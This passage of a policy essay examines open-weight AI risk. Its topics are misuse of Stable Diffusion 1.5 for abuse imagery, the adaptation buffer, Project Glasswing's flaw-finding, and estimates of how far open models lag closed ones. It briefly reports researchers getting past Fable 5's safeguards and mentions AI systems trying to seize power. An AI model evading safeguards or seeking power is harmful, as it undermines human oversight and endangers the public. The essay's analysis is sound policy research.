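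In the month before Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, Hugging Face counted more than 6 million downloads, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). Hawkins and colleagues reported 3 million downloads a month for about January 2025, roughly half as many five months later. Runway's page disappeared just as Flux was becoming popular, so the drop could be due to the removal, a better competitor, or both.

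In November 2024 Thorn reported that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among offenders, who usually used variants that hobbyists had trained further on explicit images of adults. Thorn had shared a draft in August, so the finding may apply to the months before the removal. The model was about two years old by then, and Stability AI had released several successors.

For these offenders, though, the successors were probably not better. Stability AI says it trained them on filtered data. Thorn attributes the unusual risk of version 1.5 largely to its training data, which included abuse images and combined explicit images of adults with ordinary pictures of children. A newer model can be better for almost every purpose and still not replace an older one for a particular misuse.

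The scale of the harm is harder to establish. Thorn found that photorealistic AI images made up only about 1% of the abuse files in a sample of offender communities, and that this share was fairly stable. Kamachee and colleagues note that the main US reporting line received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, but those reports also cover other kinds of exploitation and many other models.

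Image abuse is also a favourable case for the absolute view, because victims can do nothing to make themselves harder to depict. By contrast, people keep updating the software that an old model with good hacking skills could be used to attack.

### How quickly people move on

Stable Diffusion 1.5 has lost popularity among people who build on image models. Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, collected 63,288 adapters from a large download site. An adapter is a small add-on file that specialises a model in a style or subject. Of the adapters collected, 68.7% were for Flux, 18.5% for the later Stable Diffusion model SDXL, and 4.0% for version 1.5. Flux was less than two years old when the paper appeared. Flux accounted for only 28% of the popular variants that Hawkins and colleagues sampled around the end of 2024, though they chose their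 sample differently.

Even 4% is about 2,500 adapters, and an adapter made in 2023 still works with the 2022 weights. The figures measure what people build on, not how often anyone uses the result.

Language models seem to turn over faster. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. The analysis focused on the year to November 2025. Early in that year, two DeepSeek models handled over half of the tokens that went to open models. By the end, no open model had more than about a quarter, and five to seven models shared the traffic fairly evenly. New models gained a substantial share within weeks, and models whose developers stopped improving them tended to lose theirs. However, traffic to open models was growing, so a model could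 lose half its share without losing any users.

About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later, a much higher share than among people who started later. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these early users had work no previous model could do, built their systems around the first model that could, and then had little reason to switch. Both models are closed and five months is not long, but an attacker with a working method would have the same reason not to switch models.

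OpenRouter can count only the requests that pass through it. People often run small models on their own machines, as Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge, and no central service records that use. Anybody planning a crime has more reason than most to run models this way. Download counts are flawed too, because they include repeat downloads by the same computer and exclude copies that people pass to each other. The Internet Watch Foundation describes offenders keeping specialised models on offline devices and exchanging them over encrypted networks. It believes there are far more of these models than its analysts can find.

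Removals make the public download figures even harder to interpret. In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would remove all deepfakes of identifiable people. The Oxford Internet Institute (2025) welcomed the decision and expected it to eliminate all 35,000 models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted. But Kamachee and colleagues found a website that archives material from Civitai to evade its moderation. When downloads fall after a removal, people may have lost interest, moved to another site or already have the copy they wanted.

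A drop in a model's total usage hardly reduces the risk of a rare attack, because someone who would use the model for a biological attack may still have a copy after ordinary users abandon it.

### When attackers switch as well

Attackers like better tools, so they may abandon an old release even if it still works. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports that the foundation's analysts saw 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. Many more open video models became available in 2025. The totals also depend on where the analysts look, but an increase this large suggests that offenders adopted the new tools quickly.

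Kamachee and colleagues found that explicit AI video in general was similarly concentrated on newer models. Wan 2.x, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 94% of the explicit videos they could link to a model on Civitai. It also accounted for 62% of the search results for explicit video models on Civitai and the archive site. On the Reddit forums they searched, the older Stable Video Diffusion still had slightly more of the results, 46% to 40%, although search results are a rough guide because they include old posts.

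Once attackers switch to newer models, the weights they used before lose most of their importance. But the newer models can do the same harm and often more, so the capability remains as dangerous as before. Since nobody can withdraw released models, the number of open models that satisfy c ≥ r(t) keeps growing unless r rises.

The first open model to reach r is therefore the release that matters most. Blocking it would delay the danger until another developer published an equivalent, perhaps only a few months later. Newer open models will prolong the danger, so expecting them to surpass this one soon is no reason to approve it.

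An old release can also regain importance. If governments stopped new open releases, or developers found safeguards that users could not remove, the best unrestricted model would be one from before the change, and attackers could go back to it if it still met their needs. Something like this may already have happened on a small scale with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which offenders still preferred in 2024 after Stability AI had started filtering the training data for its successors.

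## The view that the lag is time to prepare

People who take this view accept that a dangerous capability will spread and stay dangerous. They think blocking a dangerous release can still be worthwhile, even though it might delay the danger by only a few months, because defenders can use those months. They want policy to make good use of this preparation time, the interval in which defenders know of a capability before it is freely available.

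### Why spread is hard to stop

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wrote *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in response to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. They want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into the models. Toner agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that even one could be catastrophic. But she expects indefinite restriction to fail because, as Pilz and colleagues showed, better chips and algorithms keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability.

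*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives GPT-3 as an example. Two years after OpenAI trained it, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost, and 29 organisations have since trained models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

Toner therefore separates policies that target the frontier from those that target a fixed capability. A government that wants to know who can build the most advanced systems only needs to watch the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. But if it wants to stop novices from engineering smallpox, it must watch more people every year, because Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later.

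She asks readers to imagine that nuclear technology had developed in the same way, so that a bomb needed less uranium and less enrichment each year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real inspectors can use the same 20% enrichment threshold for decades because the critical mass does not change.

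Some supporters of open weights stop after showing that restriction would be oppressive and ineffective. Toner objects that this leaves the danger in place. She proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", meaning time to prepare. Tests on a closed model show which attacks people will soon be able to attempt with an open one, so defenders know what to prepare for.

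For hacking, she suggests training the operators of power grids and similar systems, building the best models' capabilities into common security software, and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring for outbreaks. She offers these measures as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Many of the measures do not involve AI, so the plan does not depend on defenders' models outperforming attackers' models.

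Toner accepts some restrictions. She approves of developers keeping new frontier models private for a while, because this lengthens the buffer, and of better forecasting, because this starts it earlier. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Scott Alexander expects six months' warning to help against AI systems that try to seize power, but Toner is less hopeful because nobody has experience adapting to machines more capable than humans.

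### Between a capability and a harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps where defenders could intervene: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Governments and developers can act on the first two steps by changing what is built or who gets it. Once the weights are public, defenders are mostly left with adaptation, which means reducing the damage from a capability people already have.

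In one of their examples, a criminal uses a language model to write spear-phishing messages, fraudulent messages tailored to each recipient. The criminal sends them to employees of an arms manufacturer, gets into the company's computers, and sells the designs of a weapon to a foreign state.

Bernardi and colleagues use *avoidance* to mean making an attack harder to attempt, which the company can do by hiding its employees' names and contact details. If the messages arrive anyway, *defence* means stopping them from working. The company can train its staff, install software that flags suspicious messages, and require a second employee's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files. If the criminal still gets in, *remedy* means limiting the consequences. The company could have planted misleading documents among the real ones, and the government could make working for the foreign state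 less attractive to engineers who know how to build the weapon.

None of these measures requires the criminal to lose access to the model. But there are fewer ways to counter some harms. The defenses against sexual deepfakes, for example, are mostly criminal penalties and the removal of images.

Adaptation can also be slow, because governments and institutions have to identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. Bernardi and colleagues note that action on smoking came decades after its effects were widely understood.

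### Whether there is enough time

The question for a regulator is then whether the preparation time exceeds the time defenders need. Let P be the preparation time, N the time needed to protect a particular target, and w the time defenders wait before they start. After the open release, the target remains exposed for

danger period = max(0, N + w − P).

The same release can therefore have a danger period of zero for one target and of years for another.

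Suppose an open model will match a closed model's hacking skills in four months, and defenders start preparing at once. The maker of a web server needs two weeks to confirm a flaw and two more to write a patch. It then gives customers 45 days to install the patch before it publishes the details, which is a common interval. The whole process takes about 2.4 months, so the patch is in place before the open model catches up.

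Now suppose a hospital has scanners that run on software their manufacturer no longer updates. The hospital has to find the money, choose new machines, install them and train its staff, which might take two years. It could instead move the scanners to a separate network in five months. The hospital figures are invented, but they show how the outcome depends on the target:

| Measure | Time needed | Exposure with a 4-month lag | Exposure with an 8-month lag |
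|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the web server | 2.4 months | none | none |
| Isolate the scanners | 5 months | 1 month | none |
| Replace the scanners | 24 months | 20 months | 16 months |

Four extra months make no difference to the server, and the hospital is still exposed for more than a year if it relies on replacement. The extra time matters most for the workaround. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) makes a similar point about computer chips, which can stay in service for decades. When a chip has a flaw, giving defenders early notice so that they can find workarounds is much easier than retrofitting the hardware once attacks have begun.

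*The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks may have been enough for companies that control their own software to prepare, but that preparing for biological threats takes far longer because it requires vaccines, stockpiles and resilient infrastructure.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use such a lag to prepare. It had used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

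In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including some in power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws after the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), by October Anthropic had put the total at 129,000 or more verified flaws found between April and July, whether or not they had been repaired.

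Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fixed their own code faster. Customers of another Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

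By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 possible flaws in open-source projects. It had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629 of those, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old and others may have been false alarms, so the percentage understates how well maintainers were doing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 flaws marked as fixed. On either count, checking and repairing flaws took much more of the interval than finding them.

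It is harder to say how much danger this removed. VulnCheck, a security company, linked 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic and knew of only two that attackers had exploited. Defenders may have fixed the important flaws in time, or many of the flaws may never have been much use to attackers. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that outsiders could not judge the results because Anthropic withheld the details. Anthropic's reason was that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers.

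### The June restrictions

The US government also restricted access, though it is less clear that this gave defenders useful time. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

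By Anthropic's account, the order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic tested several weaker models and found that they could identify the same flaws. If so, the restriction gave no extra time to prepare for that ability, since attackers could already get it elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. The government's public explanation was vaguer. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

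The order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. It did not cover Mythos Preview, so Glasswing's work could continue with the older model. The main gain was a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

### What delay costs

Restricting a model keeps out some people who would have used it to protect themselves. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large American companies, while a small hospital or a foreign water company had to wait. Ee and Kraprayoon add that restricted access delays the model's other benefits and makes a developer's claims about it hard to check.

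The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions may concentrate power in a few companies and government agencies. Restrictions may also divert money and attention from the defences that the delay should give people time to build.

Developers can reduce some of these drawbacks by relaxing safeguards for vetted users. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. The Hacker News reports that in a test of 50 cybersecurity tasks, the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users with basic defensive access, and none for users authorised to carry out simulated attacks. Many vetted defenders therefore still cannot use all of the model's capabilities.

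### If nobody acts, or nobody knows

A buffer does little good if defenders don't use it to prepare. Ee and Kraprayoon compare this with China's experience of Covid-19. Strict controls kept infections low for two years, but China vaccinated too few elderly people and used vaccines less potent than Western ones, so many people died when the controls ended.

They want governments to decide which defenders need help first, turn frontier models into tools those defenders can use, and send engineers to install them. They doubt the market will do this for hospitals and utilities, which are a small and fragmented group of customers. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital equipment, but access to a model does not give a hospital the staff to use such tools.

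The lag helps less when defenders wait before they start preparing, a delay the formula represents as w. If the hospital waits four months before it starts isolating its scanners, a four-month lag does not shorten the danger period, which is still the full five months. The lag still postpones the harm, which has some value, but a regulator who relies on it to justify a release should count only the months that defenders are likely to use.

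Defenders also can't start preparing until they know about the capability. Anthropic was already using an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, between five and nine weeks before the announcement on 7 April. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the public first learned of the model about two weeks before the announcement, when Anthropic accidentally leaked its existence. Anthropic spent some of the earlier weeks looking for flaws, but most defenders could not yet prepare.

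If an open model catches up L months after a closed developer first has the capability, and the developer keeps it secret for s months, the preparation time is L − s. A four-month lag with two months of secrecy leaves two months, which is too short even for the web server's patch. Secrecy might also slow open developers, since they cannot train on a model's outputs without access to it.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that heavy-handed restrictions could make this worse. A company that finds dangerous biological skills in its next model may hesitate to tell a government that might respond with a ban, and they see no mechanism that would force the company to disclose them. After the June dispute, Anthropic promised US agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, but the promise is voluntary and covers only Anthropic.

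Forecasting can partly make up for late disclosure. Toner points out that OpenAI said its Deep Research system was close to helping novices create known biological threats, and she argues that preparation should have started then. But a dangerous capability doesn't have to appear in a closed model first. She also warns that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, which could leave almost no time to prepare.

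## How far behind open-weight models are

The catch-up lag matters to all three views because it affects how far ahead of attackers a defender with the best closed model can be, how late a dangerous capability reaches the public, and how many months defenders have to prepare. Estimates for 2026 range from two to ten months, with most estimates for general ability between three and six. Much of the spread comes from differences in method.

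### Epoch's two estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best open and best closed scores on its capabilities index, the ECI, over time and measured the horizontal distance between the two lines. The lag varied widely over that period. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. But in the summer of 2024 there was no lag, because Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored about the same as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

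Epoch AI revisited the question in May 2026 with a somewhat different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. It found an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11).

An ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results, so Epoch needed a rule for deciding when one model is significantly better than another. It used a statistical method called the bootstrap. Epoch drew many random samples from its benchmark results, with some results appearing several times in a sample and others not at all, and recalculated every model's score from each sample. It treated an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations, so an open model can count as level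 even if the closed model beats it in the other 95%. When Epoch instead required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The rule makes such a difference because the closed frontier moves in steps. If an open model falls just short of a closed model, the strict test counts the lag from that closed model's release, even if the next step up came months later. GLM-5.1, which Z.ai released on 7 April 2026, is an extreme case. In May it scored 149.94 to GPT-5's 150.00, so the strict test put it eight months behind. When Epoch AI recalculated the index in September, GLM-5.1's score rose to 150.85, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, although the model itself had not changed. The earliest closed model still ahead of it was Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag fell to 4.6 months.

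The lenient test avoids treating a 0.06-point difference as meaningful, but it also tends to produce shorter lags because it can count an open model as caught up when it is still slightly behind. Four months is probably the better figure for a government worried that a capability may already be public, while six months suits one that wants to be fairly sure open models have reached it.

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI, but no later model has led for much more than three months.

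### Lag at release and afterwards

On 3 December 2026, the AI researcher Raschka (2026) published a simpler calculation in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's better-known Intelligence Index is less suitable for comparisons over several years because its tests change from version to version. For each open model, Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public.

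The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Earlier releases fall in the same range, with Llama 3.1-405B 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days.

By 3 December, 29 days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The lag of the best open model grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better one. If each leading open model starts L months behind and the next one arrives R months later, the lag climbs from L to L + R before it drops back, so

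average lag = L + R/2.

If the lag is 64 days at release and leading open releases come three months apart, the average lag over all days would be about 3.6 months. Much of the apparent disagreement between Raschka's two months and Epoch's four may therefore arise because Raschka measures the lag on the day of release, while Epoch averages it over every day.

Preparation time depends on the lag at release, because attackers can use the weights from that day on. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, that lag was about two months, compared with the four months assumed in the hospital example.

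Both methods measure the lag from a closed model's public release, although its developer has had it for longer. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after training it. The analysis estimates a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February 2026. Amazon Ergo scored about as well as Fable 5, so counting from the end of Fable's training would lengthen Ergo's lag from 175 days to 289.

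Open developers also hold models back before release, though usually for less time, so this figure overstates how far behind they are technically. But it is a fair estimate of how long the capability existed before the public could download it.

### Public and private tests

Open-weight models lag about twice as long on private benchmarks, whose questions the testers keep secret, as on public ones. Developers can see the questions in a public benchmark and train their models on similar questions, which they can't do as easily with a private one.

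This result comes from a comparison of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each benchmark, the researchers set thresholds, usually at every 5%, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. This gave them about 110 intervals. For example, when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, it crossed several thresholds that OpenAI's o1-preview had crossed 4.3 months earlier. In 2026 the lag was 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones.

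Open models may lag further on private tests because their developers tune them to public tests more than closed developers do. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this and warns that its index may understate the gap. Two problems with the testing would also make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. To keep their questions secret, some testers avoid Chinese developers' servers and run the models through other hosting companies, which sometimes set them up with small faults that lower the scores. Some of the private benchmarks are also only partly private, and closed developers had more access to them.

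Other tests that developers had little chance to prepare for also suggest a lag longer than Epoch's four-month average. Open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture, according to Epoch AI, and six to seven months behind on hacking. Epoch also gave six models eleven tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and building data tools. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that no model reliably met Epoch's standards, but closed models did best on well-defined tasks, and open models struggled even with those.

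The lag also varies by task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked first for building websites in a contest that developers judge by blind vote. Mozilla reports that it scored 88.3 on a test of working in a computer terminal, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

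Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A supporter or a critic of open weights could choose among these tests to show Kimi K3 ahead, level or behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 might outscore Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic has built better products around its model and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

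### One model, four lags

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Cloutier and colleagues also compared the two models, using tests of programming, web research and customer service.

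| Measure | Closed model used for comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb's calculation from an index of general ability | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's own tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues' mix of tests | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| ECI, strict test, September scores | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 months |

The release dates are the same in every row, so the difference must come from the choice of tests and the rule for what counts as a match. The rows also measure slightly different things. GLM-5.2 had overtaken GPT-5.2 on Cloutier and colleagues' tests, but was still a point below Gemini 3 Pro on the ECI. A regulator who has read only one of these assessments could easily misjudge the gap by a factor of two. For a decision about a particular harm, a test of the skills involved would be more useful than any of these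 assessments.

### Kimi K2.5 after its release

These estimates all describe whichever open model is best at the time. To judge a past release, a regulator needs to follow one fixed model. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and described it in a technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). According to Artificial Analysis (2026), it was then the leading open-weight model. Its ECI score was 148.2. The table shows how many points separated it from the best closed model on several dates.

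| Date | Best closed model | Gap on May scores | Gap on September scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 11.1 | 13.5 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | – | 14.3 |
| 23 October | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | – | about 21 |

The two columns differ because Epoch recalculates all scores together whenever it adds models or test results. Kimi K2.5 kept the same score, but GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7, which retroactively widened the April gap by more than two points. The last row compares the score of 169 that Mantell and Stewart give for the two leaders in October with Kimi K2.5's score from September. Because those scores come from different calculations, the gap could be off by a couple of points.

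Even so, the gap roughly tripled in nine months. The frontier gained 14 points over this period, compared with about 10 expected from Epoch's trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. That difference is within the normal scatter of individual models around the trend.

A fixed model's lag in time is its lag at release plus its age. On the strict test, the first closed model to beat Kimi K2.5 was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so Kimi K2.5 was 5.7 months behind when it came out and 14.5 months behind by 23 October.

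Kimi K2.5's replacement time was much shorter. GLM-5.1 overtook it on 7 April, ten weeks after its release, and Moonshot's own Kimi K2.6 followed two weeks later, scoring 151.0. The scores are so close that both dates are somewhat uncertain. Kimi K2.5 could also work with images, which no earlier leading open model could do. For people who needed that, Kimi K2.6 was the safer substitute, so the replacement time was twelve weeks. Artificial Analysis lists two more open models with comparable scores from April, Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. So by May, withdrawing Kimi K2.5 would have changed little for most users, even if Moonshot could have done it.

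Later releases led for similar periods. GLM-5.2 overtook Kimi K2.6 after eight weeks, and Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 about a month later, with a jump of five points. Kimi K3.1 Pro followed less than four months after Kimi K3. Leading open models in 2026 have therefore held the lead for one to four months, except GLM-5.1, which held it for 13 days. This is shorter than the relative half-life of five or six months.

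Two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, made every model in this sequence. The best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, according to Raschka's figures. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, open models would probably take longer to replace.

### What sustains the lag

**Computing power.** Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10^24 operations. Its estimates for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which it calls speculative, are about 11 and 86 times as large. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored less than two points below GPT-5 and slightly above Grok 4.

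Better algorithms alone don't easily explain this. Pilz and colleagues give a rate for image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result halves every nine months. At that rate, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5. Efficiency may be improving faster for language models, the estimates of computing power may be wrong, or the benchmarks may overstate how capable Kimi K2.5 is.

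Followers also have an easier job than leaders. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer makes an advance, such as training models to reason at length before answering, and others then work out how it did so. The leader has to fund all the ideas that fail, while followers can concentrate on the one that worked.

Money still seems to matter. The lag on Epoch's index has disappeared only once, after Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. Meta trained that model with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, more than Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 and over six times as many as for Kimi K2.5. This is only one case, but it suggests that an open developer can catch up by spending as much as a closed one.

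Computing power also affects who can use a model after its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than any consumer graphics card has. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer card matched the frontier within a year. An attacker with a home computer may therefore be several months further behind than one who can rent a cluster of servers.

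A developer can also use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers to a large number of prompts and training its own model to give similar ones. This saves much of the cost of producing good examples, but the developer can't start until it has access to the stronger model, so distillation shortens the lag without removing it.

How much open developers benefit from distillation is disputed. The forum essay *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* argues that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude models, probably Fable, but that distillation doesn't come close to fully explaining Kimi K3. It notes that Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. That counts against a sudden gain from copying Fable, but Chinese developers may have been distilling closed models all along, in which case the trend already includes the benefit.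 Moonshot attributes the improvement to changes it made to the model's design and training.

The autumn of 2026 brought a partial test of whether Chinese developers depended on copying American models. American companies and security agencies had stepped up their measures against distillation, according to 佘 (2026), *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng. For about two months Chinese developers released nothing that attracted much attention, and some observers concluded that they had depended on copying. Then Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as the clearest evidence against that conclusion.

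This evidence is weaker than it seems. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, as Franzen reports, so most of the work behind it predates the new measures. Moonshot could also have collected outputs from closed models before access became harder. The next large model that a Chinese company trains from scratch will be a better test. If it arrives on schedule and performs well, restricting distillation probably won't lengthen the lag by much.

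How far open-weight models lag depends on whether developers choose to release the weights of good models. Meta did so with Llama 3.1-405B in 2024, but in April 2026 it kept the weights of its new model, Muse Spark, private. Muse Spark scored 1.7 points higher on the September ECI than GLM-5.1, which had come out the day before, so Meta could have narrowed the gap by releasing its weights. Alibaba has released many smaller models but also kept the weights of Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus private.

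Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026 and that Washington debated a ban but decided against one. Amazon also released an open-weight model, Ergo, in December.

The gap can depend heavily on a single company's decision. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This delay accounts for 12 of the 64 days in Raschka's figure. 佘 cites Artificial Analysis's estimate that publishing the weights would cut the gap on the Intelligence Index from 12 points to 3. The gap would have stayed at 12 if Moonshot had kept the model private, as Meta did with Muse Spark.

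### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. Open models took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. In the era of models that work as agents, they took 4.8 months if the era begins with Claude Opus 4.5, or 6 months if it begins with GPT-5.2. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. But three eras are very few for a trend, and a fall from 8.5 months to 6 is well short of a halving.

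In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, by contrast, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private tests. The two results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first model of an era, and closed developers may have moved far beyond that model in the meantime. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four between its two estimates, but the confidence interval for the first included both figures.

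Mozilla's estimates from METR's task horizons would imply that the lag is closing quickly. Its lag of 4.4 months corresponds to closed models handling tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones. But it also finds that the horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. If both rates continued, the ratio would fall to 1 after

log₂(1.74) / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months,

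and open models would draw level in the summer of 2027. Mozilla describes its calculation as a simplified reproduction and makes no such prediction. The lag of 4.4 months is a more useful result than the difference between the two growth rates, since a small error in either rate would move the crossing date by many months.

In mid-2026 Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, looked at a popular chart of how far open-weight models lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin presented this as a forecast in *Prediction* (Dborin 2026), then explained why he doubted it. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. The lag in coding had dropped from 15 months to one or two,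 but on most other tests it had grown moderately.

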